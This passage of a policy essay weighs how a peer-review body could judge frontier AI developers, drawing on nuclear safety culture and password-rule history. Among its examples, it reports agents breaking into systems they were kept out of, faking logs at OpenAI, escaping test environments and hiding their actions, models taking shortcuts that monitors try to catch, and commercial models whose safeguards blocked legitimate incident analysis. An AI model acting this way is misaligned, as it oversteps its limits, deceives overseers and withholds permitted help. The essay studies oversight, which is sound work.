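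Anthropic's discovery is encouraging because one company's disclosure led a competitor to look for the same problem, which did not happen after Davis-Besse. It also shows a weakness in deadlines that run from the date of discovery. All three break-ins went unnoticed for months, yet Anthropic would have met such a deadline by reporting promptly once it had searched.

### Criteria that reviewers could use now

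Roles are the easiest part of incident response to put into a criterion. It could require a developer to name someone on duty at all hours who can stop any test or training run, and someone else who must approve restarting it. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules on both. Rivals would have little reason to object, since SB 53 already makes large developers explain in their safety frameworks how they identify and respond to critical incidents. The criterion is also plausibly valid, because OpenAI resumed testing in July before anyone understood what the agents were doing. A reviewer could check it by calling the duty engineer at two in the morning, and the wording should not need changing for years.

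Deadlines need more care. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rightly puts the burden of proof on staff who want to continue. The 27 June alert was genuine, so the rule would have required staff to stop the test, but only if they had classed the alert as severe, and they evidently didn't think it was. Other companies may need a different limit, because pausing a large training run costs much more than pausing a test.

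A deadline for telling victims and other companies should be measured from more than one date. The developer could record when the first sign appeared, when staff recognised an incident and when it told the people affected. OpenAI did well on the last step, going public a day after it made the connection, but it took about eight weeks from the first signs to make that connection. Two review teams might disagree by a few days about when the first sign appeared, but they would still learn far more from the time between first sign and recognition than from whether the company met a 72-hour deadline.

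Drills suit peer review particularly well because reviewers can watch them. A review team could give on-call staff an invented alert based on the one in June and see whether they pause the activity, whom they call and whether they find an earlier warning filed by another department. A drill could also check whether the company has a vetted open model ready to run itself, as Hugging Face now advises. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack data, so the staff switched to an open model that they could run themselves.

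Keeping records may be the most valuable requirement, since Anthropic could find its old incidents only because it still had the evidence. Given the faked logs at OpenAI, a company should also keep a copy of its records where its models can't alter it. The EU code requires companies to keep incident reports for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but complete records of every agent's actions would take up far more space than those reports. Companies could reasonably start by keeping records of ordinary activity for a shorter period and records connected with an alert for a longer one.

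### Criteria that need more cases

Severity is much harder to put into a criterion. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, while the Kill Switch Act would require reports at 10 deaths or $100 million. Neither threshold helps much in rating the Hugging Face incident, which was minor by the harm it caused but very serious if the aim is to learn what models can now do. A scale could rate actual and potential harm separately, but people would still disagree about potential harm because nobody has seen enough incidents to know which kinds tend to lead to worse ones.

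Causes are hard to establish for a different reason. Working out why a model misbehaved may mean searching its training data and running it again in similar situations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR thinks outside investigators need, including full transcripts, interviews with staff and use of the models. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. OpenAI had its own data and a strong reason to find the answer, yet it said only that certain training "may have contributed". Reviewers can reasonably ask whether a company investigated thoroughly and tested its explanation, but they shouldn't mark it down for failing to find a definite cause.

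Near misses are the most attractive source of experience because there are so many of them, but companies have no common definition of one. In May 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, METR published 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some had escaped their test environments or hidden what they had done. The count therefore can't be turned into a rate or used to compare companies. A single training run could produce a huge number of near misses if every attempt to get around a restriction counts. Counting only the alarming attempts would reduce the number, but each company would decide for itself what is alarming, and the most conscientious may look the worst.

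Arnold and Llerena suggest basing reports on what would most change people's understanding of the risks. That aim suits a regulator with time to write detailed rules, but it is too vague for an engineer handling an alert. The Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, which Ziosi co-wrote, also treats how to sort incident reports as a design choice that California still has to make. For now, a peer-review body could ask companies to log near misses by their own definitions and let reviewers read a sample, without scoring companies on how many they log.

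### Whether reporting would create the missing experience

Probably the strongest reason to start early is that nobody can write a sound severity scale without cases, and companies won't share enough cases unless something requires them to. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that it makes little sense for the law to require a report only when a model has deceived its developer and the risk has grown, because officials often can't tell whether either has happened until they have a report. INPO also built up its recommendations from events as members reported them. SAFA's planners already intend to write standards for reporting safety incidents.

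Reporting alone wasn't enough at Davis-Besse, however. The manufacturer and the regulator both knew about the event, but neither warned operators at other plants. An AI body would need staff to read the reports, write recommendations and send them to every member, and its reviewers would have to check what members did about them. Without those staff, members would gain very little experience from a reporting rule.

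Companies also have reasons to say less than they know. Within about five weeks of OpenAI's admission, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Those are legitimate responses to a serious break-in, but lawyers at other companies will have noticed that the responses followed a voluntary disclosure. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asked for legal certainty so that developers could share what they learn from incidents. A peer-review body can't provide legal certainty by itself, but it could keep reports among its members, as INPO does.

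The body could begin by requiring a report whenever a model reaches a system or network that its operators meant to keep it out of. That rule would cover the first signs at OpenAI in May, the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three break-ins, and nobody would have to prove deception or estimate the chance of catastrophe. Two reviewers who compared what a model had permission to use with what it used should usually agree. The rule would miss people misusing a model through its normal service, and it might bring in too many trivial cases. After a year, though, the body would have comparable incidents from several companies, which it could use to draft its first severity scale.

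## Whether safety culture can be judged by reviewers

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in agreed not to assess OpenAI's response, so their account doesn't explain why staff who saw warnings let the tests continue. OpenAI's safety culture may be part of the reason, but safety culture is hard to judge from a company's written policies. Nuclear reviewers, who have been trying to judge it for decades, are fairly good at spotting signs of a weak safety culture but much less sure how many signs should worry them.

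### How nuclear reviewers judge it

Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine what people do when safety competes with other goals, such as output or a deadline. INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) attributes it to a "collective commitment" by leaders and staff to put safety first. A plant with excellent procedures can still have a poor safety culture if its staff skip them when busy.

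Reviewers use surveys, interviews, observation and records. George Felgate, then a vice president of INPO, explained in June 2003 how its teams combined them, according to an NRC transcript. INPO assumed that an unhealthy culture would produce visible symptoms. In the simulator, reviewers watched what crews did when the written procedure didn't quite fit the situation. Some crews might continue while unsure, and others might follow the text without understanding what a switch did elsewhere in the plant. Reviewers also looked for leaks and faulty equipment, then checked whether staff had already reported them. If a safety system was due to be out of service for ten hours and was out for twelve, they asked why, even if the rules allowed the extra time.

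The reviewers' own jobs helped with the interviews. A reviewer who ran a control room at another plant could sit beside an operator for several days, notice a fault and ask about it. Felgate considered it a red flag if the operator had reported the fault three times and nobody had fixed it.

One of the NRC's safety advisers asked how many symptoms it took before INPO decided a culture wasn't good enough. Felgate answered by describing INPO's failure at Davis-Besse and didn't give a number.

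### What INPO missed at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977, had a much more serious problem in 2002. On 5 March, staff found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel liner still held in the reactor's pressure, and it wasn't designed to. GAO called it the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

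The NRC had recommended that the plants most at risk inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown in the spring, and the NRC let the plant run until 16 February. FirstEnergy's own investigation found that managers had focused on production and done the minimum to satisfy regulations, as the NRC's *Proceedings of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Safety Culture Workshop* (2003) records.

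INPO's scores for the plant just before 2002 don't appear to be public, but some findings from its January 1993 evaluation are. The NRC (1994) discussed them in a letter to a senator after a campaign group compared INPO's findings with the NRC's own. INPO's five findings included poor teamwork among operators in simulated emergencies and radiation technicians who didn't know the lessons of earlier overexposures. The executive summary left out all five and mentioned only strengths. The evaluation took place nine years before anyone found the cavity, so it can't show what INPO knew about the corrosion. But a failure to learn from other plants' experience was also one of the weaknesses behind the 2002 event.

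Felgate's account is the best evidence on the later years. He said INPO had identified "probably more than half" of the organisational weaknesses that led to the corrosion. For example, it found that engineers weren't rigorous enough and was concerned that supervisors spent too little time watching and coaching their staff. But INPO never put these findings together, so it didn't give FirstEnergy's leaders a compelling warning. This is INPO's own account, given with hindsight, though it reflects poorly on INPO.

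Davis-Besse's internal checkers gave false reassurance. At an August 2002 meeting recorded by the NRC (2002), Lew Myers, FirstEnergy's chief operating officer for nuclear plants, said the plant's quality assurance staff had reported a thorough cleaning of the reactor lid in 2000. A simple check of the records might have helped more. Myers told the same meeting that an owners' group had promised the NRC that plants would inspect their reactor lids at every refuelling shutdown. If staff found a cubic inch of boron deposits, engineers would identify the source before restarting. Davis-Besse's procedures didn't implement this promise, and Myers said that neither INPO nor the NRC had challenged the plant about it.

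### How INPO came to define safety culture

INPO's criteria had included a section called "Safety Culture" since at least 1997. By April 2003 INPO had a one-sentence working definition of the term, but *INPO and Safety Culture* (Felgate, 2003), a set of slides from that month, still listed defining it clearly as future work. INPO's reviewers had therefore spent several years applying a criterion on a subject that INPO thought it needed to define better.

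Davis-Besse sped up that work. In November 2002, INPO issued an event report requiring urgent action, its first since 1997. INPO told every station to discuss the case with its managers, assess its own safety culture, and list any odd plant behaviour that people had come to accept. It collected the self-assessments, partly to find out what its members considered a healthy culture.

INPO published eight principles of safety culture in November 2004, with observable attributes under each. By January 2006, its evaluations specifically covered them, according to the *Industry Safety Culture Presentation* (2006). In December 2012, INPO replaced the principles with ten traits, because it and the NRC had been using different terms, which confused the people who ran the plants. An addendum matched the traits to the old principles and to the NRC's terms. NRC staff published their own document on the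 shared terms, *Safety Culture Common Language* (Keefe, Frahm and colleagues, 2014), in March 2014. The NRC had issued a policy statement on safety culture in June 2011, but Lochbaum's *NRC and Safety Culture* (2014) complained that it didn't require plants to have a good culture.

An AI body could save time by starting from INPO's traits, since many need little adaptation. Under one, staff are expected to show that an action is safe before proceeding, rather than to show that it is unsafe before stopping. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI adopted much the same rule for its most severe alerts.

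Turning such traits into numbers is harder. At the 2003 workshop, the Nuclear Energy Institute's representative said that objectivity was "not possible", and the safety consultant Thomas Murley doubted that anyone could measure culture quantitatively. FirstEnergy still tried, using colour-coded measures. One was red if fewer than 13 percent of staff had reported a problem in the past 30 days and green if more than 17 percent had. It makes sense to treat reports as a good sign, but a manager could turn this measure from red to green by telling all staff to file one.

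### Whether culture scores track safety

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) provides the best evidence that culture scores are meaningful. Morrow and Barnes worked for the NRC and Koves for INPO, which owns the survey data. They invited 6,333 randomly chosen workers to take an online survey between June and August 2010. They got 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites (97 percent of the American plants then operating), an average of 46 per site.

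Workers rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 to 7. The researchers cut the survey from 110 statements to 60, grouped them into nine themes and averaged the answers for each site. They compared these averages with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship in which problems fell as culture scores rose, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. The table shows seven of the measures.

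| Measure of problems at the plant | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Level of extra NRC oversight | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
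| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Across the 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations were statistically significant, and all 13 linked a better culture score to fewer problems. Chance alone would produce about one significant correlation. The measures overlap, so they aren't 22 separate pieces of evidence, but the relationship is probably real. Squaring the significant correlations shows that it is modest, with culture scores accounting for roughly 7 to 20 percent of the differences between plants on those measures.

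None of this shows that a better culture caused the better performance. Staff at a plant with several emergency shutdowns may rate its culture lower because of them, and the 2010 figures include months before the survey began. Good managers or newer equipment could also improve both culture and performance. The 2011 results make it less likely that poor performance lowered the ratings, but they don't rule it out, since a plant that performs poorly one year often does so the next. Morrow and colleagues surveyed the plants only once and caution against drawing conclusions about cause. They also say that no established score separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one, so a reviewer couldn't use the survey to pass or fail a plant.

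An AI body would have trouble even repeating the study. With 63 sites, a correlation of about 0.25 is statistically significant, but with the six companies that signed the White House accord, it would have to be above 0.8. Reviewers could compare teams within a company or follow one company over several years, but they would probably never have enough companies to show that culture scores predict safety across the industry.

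### What is known about AI developers

Most of the public evidence on AI developers concerns their rules. California's SB 53 bars retaliation against staff who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also give those staff an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who used it, and report to the company's directors every quarter. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. With these rules, reviewers can easily check whether a channel exists, but the rules don't show whether anyone trusts it. SB 53 also doesn't obviously cover a product engineer who notices a problem outside their own job.

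Some companies have also named people who can delay a release. OpenAI said in September 2024 that a safety committee of its board could hold back a model until its concerns were resolved, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares some final decisions with the chief executive. Outsiders know little about how often anyone has used these powers to overrule people who wanted to launch. If nobody has used such a power in three years, that might be because every release was safe or because the people who held it were afraid to use it.

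No frontier developer appears to have published a staff survey like the nuclear one, and the AI Safety Index may undervalue culture. The most revealing evidence so far is how people at OpenAI acted during the weeks of missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. An INPO reviewer would recognise at least two symptoms of weak safety culture there: people let a problem linger, and staff carried on while unsure.

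### Why resignations are weak evidence

Two departures in the autumn of 2026 drew far more attention than any policy. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* also reported the views of Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science. Speaking personally rather than for the company, Hubinger judged current models low-risk but put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, which partly supports Coxon on the size of the danger.

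By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

Robinson was well placed to know, and a reviewer should take the criticism seriously, but should not rank companies by their public resignations. A company with many safety researchers has more people who might resign in protest than one with hardly any. To criticise a former employer, people also need money, another job and some confidence that they won't be sued. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing their vested shares under their exit agreements if they disparaged the company, so its earlier lack of public critics was poor evidence that staff were content. Coxon criticised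 both companies, so that criticism doesn't help a reviewer choose between them. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies, so some later departures may reflect his advice more than anything their employer did.

Nuclear complaints are better evidence because workers at every plant can take them to the same regulator. Even so, complaints per site ranged from 1 to 66 in 2010, and their link with the overall culture score was significant only in the following year. AI companies have no common channel for complaints, and there are far fewer companies to compare. It would be fairer for reviewers to interview a sample of everyone who left each company in the past year, including those who left quietly.

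### Whether companies could stage a good review

Staff who know that reviewers are coming can rehearse their answers, and managers can choose helpful people for interviews. Staff may also be most afraid to speak openly at the companies that most need criticism. Murley similarly suggested in 2003 that a utility with a poor safety culture would naturally give itself a good report. Felgate replied that the self-assessment teams he knew of included people from several utilities, that INPO would check their work, and that the first ten or so reports were quite candid.

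The 2010 survey gives some support to the sceptics. Workers scored their own responsibility for safety at 6.54 out of 7, higher than any other theme, but this theme had the weakest relationship to performance. They were more critical of their managers, whose commitment to safety scored 5.07, and those answers were much more informative. Surveys can therefore produce useful answers if they cover other people's conduct and protect respondents, but reviewers shouldn't put much weight on statements that nearly everyone would endorse.

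Staff can rehearse answers more easily than they can stage decisions. A crew can behave unusually well in a simulator, but it can't easily fake knowing what to do when the procedure doesn't cover the situation. Reviewers who watch real work for two weeks will usually see something go wrong, and can see whether people stop. A team reviewing an AI company could visit in the weeks before a release, when staff are under the most pressure, much as INPO watches plants during refuelling. It could also read the messages and drafts from an earlier release. Faking months of timestamped arguments between dozens of people would take a lot of effort, though a company could move its frankest conversations off the record.

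At Davis-Besse, however, INPO's teams saw many of the symptoms and still didn't sound the alarm. An AI review team should therefore have to write down what its findings suggest when taken together, and tell the chief executive, even if no single finding is serious. This overall judgement would be too subjective to score.

### A draft criterion on raising concerns

A criterion on concerns before a release could read:

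> Before each major release, the developer asks everyone who built or tested the model whether they have safety concerns. Staff can answer in confidence to someone outside the release team, who can delay the release until each serious concern has a written reply. The developer tells those who raised concerns what it decided and why, and doesn't penalise them.

Reviewers could take the last two releases and compare the date each concern was raised with the dates of the reply and the launch. They would talk privately to people who raised concerns and to testers who didn't, and check what happened to both groups' pay, promotions and jobs over the following year. They should also ask whoever can delay a release when they last came close to doing so.

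Rival companies would probably agree to most of this. SB 53 already requires the largest ones to provide a confidential channel for some staff, and INPO's traits include a similar process independent of line management. Companies are more likely to resist letting someone outside the release team delay a launch, especially if a competitor is about to release its own model. They might accept this if the delay had a short limit, after which the chief executive had to decide in writing.

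The evidence for validity is indirect. In the nuclear survey, plants where workers felt freer to raise concerns had fewer emergency shutdowns in both years and fewer human-error events in 2010, but the link with most other measures was weak or inconsistent. As worded, the criterion wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents were in an internal test and OpenAI wasn't releasing anything. Drafters could fix that by also applying it to large tests with reduced safeguards.

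Two review teams should agree on whether the company asked its staff for concerns and replied to them in writing before launching. They would agree less often on whether a reply was good enough, and a release with no recorded concerns would be especially hard to interpret. Reviewers shouldn't reward a company for having many concerns or few, because it could easily encourage trivial ones or discourage serious ones.

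The criterion's wording should last, since in both 2004 and 2012 INPO asked for much the same freedom to raise concerns. The term "major release" is most likely to need changing. If developers start altering their models every day, they can't consult everyone about each change, and the criterion would need to say which changes are large enough to require consultation.

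## Whether written criteria would stop practice from improving

A criterion on raising safety concerns could probably stay the same for ten years without doing much harm, but one on testing a model's hacking ability might need replacing within two. By then, companies, insurers and perhaps governments may rely on the old text. Security specialists had this problem with password rules, and it took them a long time to fix it.

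### How a criterion gets stuck

Suppose a criterion requires someone outside the testing team to read 100 transcripts from every test of a dangerous ability. An insurer adds the requirement to its policies, a large customer copies it into its contracts, and a state legislature mentions it in a law. Developers hire readers and buy software to track their reading. Managers start judging the readers by whether they finish 100 transcripts, so the readers learn to pick short ones.

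Then one company builds an AI monitor that checks every transcript and catches more cheating than the readers did. Reviewers can't give the company credit for it, because the criterion only mentions people reading transcripts. The company has to pay for the readers as well as the monitor, so its competitors have less reason to build their own. With few companies using monitors, evidence that they work builds up slowly, and the reviewing body finds it harder to justify a change. If the body does revise the criterion, the insurer, the customer and the legislature still have the old version.

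Written criteria can stop practice from improving even if everyone behaves sensibly. A reviewer comparing six companies wants to make the same check at each, and an insurer wants a question with a yes or no answer. INPO reduces the problem by letting plants carry out the intent of its guidelines in different ways. But the industry's insurer sees INPO's reports, so a plant manager may still prefer the method that reviewers expect.

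### What happened with passwords

In 2003 NIST advised that passwords should mix different types of character and that people should change them regularly, and this advice influenced office practice for years. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* explains that people choose easily guessed passwords because they struggle to memorise complicated ones. The mix of characters was meant to make guessing harder, and the regular changes to make a stolen password useless before a thief could try it.

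Many people responded to forced password changes by slightly altering their old password or reusing one from another account. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) says researchers had been discussing ending forced changes for at least 13 years. Britain's cybersecurity agency also saw little benefit in them because thieves usually use stolen passwords immediately. NIST reversed its advice in guidelines it completed in 2017, although the paper dates the change to 2016, when a draft was already public.

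Many auditors couldn't follow NIST because their own standards still required regular password changes. *On Password Expiration*, a list posted on GitHub (m33x, 2019), still listed the payment card industry's standard and Germany's cybersecurity agency as in favour of regular changes in May 2019. The card standard required a new password every 90 days on any system that handled card data or could affect the security of that data, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center's *Wait What?*. Security Magazine reported that many companies' programmes for vetting suppliers also still required regular changes. A shop owner who agreed with NIST could therefore still have to make staff change their passwords to pass a card audit.

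The German agency dropped its advice at the start of 2020, and Gerlitz and colleagues surveyed companies before and after. In 2019, only two of 83 participants explicitly said their companies didn't force regular password changes. In January 2023, 45 percent of participants said their companies still forced them. Some of these participants believed the changes improved security, and others said somebody outside their control required them. The researchers recruited participants through the agency's newsletter, so the typical German company was probably further behind.

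Card audits therefore enforced the old advice for at least two years after NIST completed its reversal, and some German companies were still under pressure to follow it more than five years after. NIST used to say that services "SHOULD NOT" require regular password changes, but its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* now says they "SHALL NOT", except when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. A company cannot comply with both this text and the 90-day card rule.

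Written standards don't explain all of the delay. Security experts have known since 2008 that MD5, an old method of scrambling stored passwords, was broken. More than a fifth of the freelance developers in a 2019 study still used it, though presumably no auditor required them to. Encrypted web connections spread faster, from about a third of the pages Firefox users visited in 2015 to nearly 80 percent of servers in 2022. The two figures measure different things, but free certificates clearly helped.

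The replacement for regular password changes was also harder to adopt. The German agency wanted companies to detect stolen accounts, for example by noticing logins from two places at once. Companies that couldn't do this could still consider regular changes, so some of the 45 percent may have been following the current advice. An auditor can check a 90-day password setting in a minute, but checking whether a company would notice a stolen account takes much longer. An AI peer-review body is likely to also struggle to drop criteria that are easy to check.

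### How often a criterion would be out of date

Suppose a criterion stays useful for L months and the reviewing body revises it every R months. If R is at most L, the criterion is never out of date. Otherwise, it is out of date for a fraction 1 − L/R of the time.

The FrontierMath benchmark illustrates how small L can be. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest set of problems, was about 5 percent when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, however, and a safety criterion might last much longer.

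If a criterion stays current for 14 months (L = 14), a five-year review cycle like ISO's would leave it out of date about 77 percent of the time (1 − 14/60 = 0.77). Quarterly revision would always keep it current. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical technology, reviews them every 3 to 12 years, according to Ziosi and colleagues. On that schedule, the criterion would be out of date between 61 and 90 percent of the time.

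These figures are too optimistic because they leave out drafting time. If the body needs six months to agree on a test and publish it, the test will be useful for only eight months after that.

| Time between revisions | Share of time out of date, with no drafting delay | With a six-month drafting delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 0% | 33% |
| 2 years | 42% | 67% |
| 5 years | 77% | 87% |

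A criterion that took more than 14 months to draft would be out of date when it was published, however often the body revised it.

The formula is too simple because it treats a criterion as fully useful until it suddenly becomes useless. It also leaves out how much harm an outdated criterion does. A mathematics test that every model passes mostly wastes time, whereas forced password changes annoyed people and encouraged bad habits. For a criterion that names no particular test, L might be ten years, and a five-year review would be good enough.

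### Broad principles and specific rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses how specific AI requirements should be, comparing rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, with principles, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". Companies can tell more easily whether they are following a rule, and regulators can enforce it with less work. But rules go out of date sooner and encourage companies to tick boxes or exploit loopholes, as Volkswagen did in its diesel emissions scandal. Principles leave companies free to invent better methods, but regulators may enforce them arbitrarily.

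Schuett and colleagues would write a specific rule only where people understand a risk well and know what behaviour would reduce it. They would also consider how much companies need legal certainty and whether companies' interests match the public's. Where those interests differ, they favour either more specific rules or close supervision of how companies apply principles.

They applied these questions to nine safety practices. They thought requirements to report information about models could be quite specific, because governments know roughly what to ask for and many companies already publish model cards. They considered security an intermediate case. The right measures depend on each company's systems, but national security experts have a lot of relevant experience. They thought evaluation requirements should stay fairly abstract, because elicitation methods were changing quickly and each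 company knew best how to get results from its own models. They also wanted voluntary standards to avoid too much detail, so their advice applies to a peer-review body.

Their 2024 finding that there were no established best practices for evaluating dangerous abilities is now partly out of date, because OpenAI and the international network of testing bodies have since published detailed advice on what evaluators should record. Criteria can therefore be specific about record-keeping but should stay broad about how hard evaluators should test.

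Schuett and colleagues expect AI requirements to become more specific as best practices emerge and regulators gain expertise. American nuclear regulation did the opposite, starting with detailed rules and moving towards broader principles from the 1990s. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators began with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology first, but nobody outside the AI companies has that advantage.

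Their approach also depends on supervisors being able to recognise good practice. They argue that judging a practice is much easier than prescribing one. That seems right for spotting a missing record or an unlocked server, but it is less convincing for judging the quality of a test. The ten safety researchers in the TASTE experiment at first agreed with each other barely more often than chance, even though they were judging written proposals and no company was trying to persuade them.

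### Ways to prevent freezing

A peer-review body could use several remedies together, and each has a cost.

| Remedy | How it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Process criteria | Companies can change tests and tools without changing the text | Vague wording, which reviewers may interpret differently |
| Scheduled revision | The body has to reconsider the text on a fixed date | Repeated drafting, and results that are hard to compare across editions |
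| Expiry dates | A criterion lapses unless the body renews it | No criterion at all if the body is late |
| Accepting equivalent methods | A company with a better method gets credit for it | Harder comparisons, and arguments over what counts as equivalent |

A process criterion on transcripts might require an independent check thorough enough to catch shortcuts, without specifying who or what does the checking. The company with the AI monitor would then pass. A company whose monitor misses half the shortcuts might also pass, unless the reviewers test the monitor.

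INPO has revised its criteria repeatedly since 1980, and Hassabis proposes updating AI tests every quarter at first. The body could keep results comparable for a while by carrying some old tasks over into each new edition and reporting the scores on them separately, though those tasks would eventually stop being useful too.

Expiry dates put the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep a criterion. If the 90-day password rule had lapsed every three years, someone would have had to defend it against a growing body of research. However, an expiry date does not remove copies of a criterion from other documents. The card industry had its own password rule, which it could keep after NIST changed its guidance. An AI body should therefore ask insurers and customers to refer to "the current edition" in their contracts instead of copying the wording. Legislators may be reluctant to do the same, since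 a private body could then change companies' legal duties by editing its own document.

To get an equivalent method accepted, the company with the monitor could run it alongside human readers on a few hundred transcripts and show the reviewers what each missed. That would cost far less than running both permanently. The company should have to supply the evidence, because otherwise reviewers would spend their visits disproving weak claims. The body could also keep a list of accepted alternatives. If three companies asked to replace the same requirement, that would be a good sign that the criterion needed revising.

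It would make sense to put anything with a number or a named benchmark in an annex that expires after a year, and to review the process criteria every two years or so. Companies could propose equivalent methods at any time. The body would have to draft the annex quickly, because even with yearly revisions, a six-month delay would leave a test that stays useful for 14 months out of date a third of the time.

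### What the laws say about changing practice

California's SB 53 largely avoids writing specific methods into law. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". It must also review the framework at least once a year and publish its reasons for any material change. These duties can accommodate changes in practice, but they are rather weak because the developer mostly decides what the consensus is. According to the Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote, California still has to settle how detailed the frameworks should be. If officials issue a detailed template, companies may start writing their frameworks just to satisfy it.

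The EU's code of practice goes further and calls for a "state-of-the-art" safety framework from companies. It also recognises that a company may achieve equal or better safety by more efficient means, and treats this as an advance worth considering for wider use. A peer-review body could include a similar clause on equivalent methods in its own criteria.

Europe's formal AI standards have fared much worse. Companies that follow a "harmonised" standard are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act, so they have a strong reason to follow the standard's exact wording. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

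That autumn, CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. These included having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Partly because the standards were missing, European lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Some of these rules now apply from December 2027 and the others from August 2028.

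The first standard took 41 months from the European Commission's request, nearly three times as long as FrontierMath's hardest problems lasted. It covers quality management, which changes more slowly than AI testing, so it should still be useful, but a benchmark chosen in 2023 would be obsolete by now. After publication, the Commission also reviews each standard against the law before giving it legal effect, according to its *General FAQ*.

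The adamleonsmith newsletter attributes the delay to complex work, limited resources, requirements with no precedent in existing standards, and the need for consensus within one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. A peer-review body with a handful of member companies could work much faster, but it would hear from fewer people, and its members might share blind spots.

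The Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points companies to the code of practice instead, although following the code doesn't give them the same legal presumption as following a standard would. The lack of a formal standard may have been lucky, because one begun in 2023 might well have described chatbots and included little about agents.

### The cost of having no criteria

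A written criterion does little harm by freezing a practice that wasn't improving anyway. Companies have commercial reasons to get better at measuring what their models can do, so a rigid criterion on testing could hold back progress. They have much less reason to let outside evaluators publish unwelcome findings. None of the twelve companies in the December 2025 study of safety frameworks had promised not to interfere with publication, and nothing suggests they were about to. Schuett and colleagues expect market pressure to make developers underinvest in safety generally.

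Ziosi and colleagues point out that established risk standards stress giving risk management enough resources, while most AI frameworks are vague about this or don't mention it. A criterion could require each developer to record how much staff and computing power it planned to give safety work and how much it actually gave. This requirement seems unlikely to stop practice from improving.

Practice can also get worse, as it did when leading developers weakened or dropped their commitments to pause. Shared criteria might have slowed that retreat, because criteria that are hard to revise are also hard to weaken. The rules could also make a criterion harder to weaken than to strengthen, for example by requiring a larger majority.

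Requiring a larger majority to remove a criterion could delay improvements. NIST improved its password advice by removing the requirement to change passwords regularly. To anyone counting requirements, that would have looked like a weaker standard, and a larger majority might have delayed it for years. A better rule would be to allow a removal only with published evidence that it is safe. Password researchers had plenty of evidence that forced changes didn't help. A company that wanted to drop a commitment to pause because its competitors were speeding up would have a commercial argument, but it would struggle to show that anyone would be safer.
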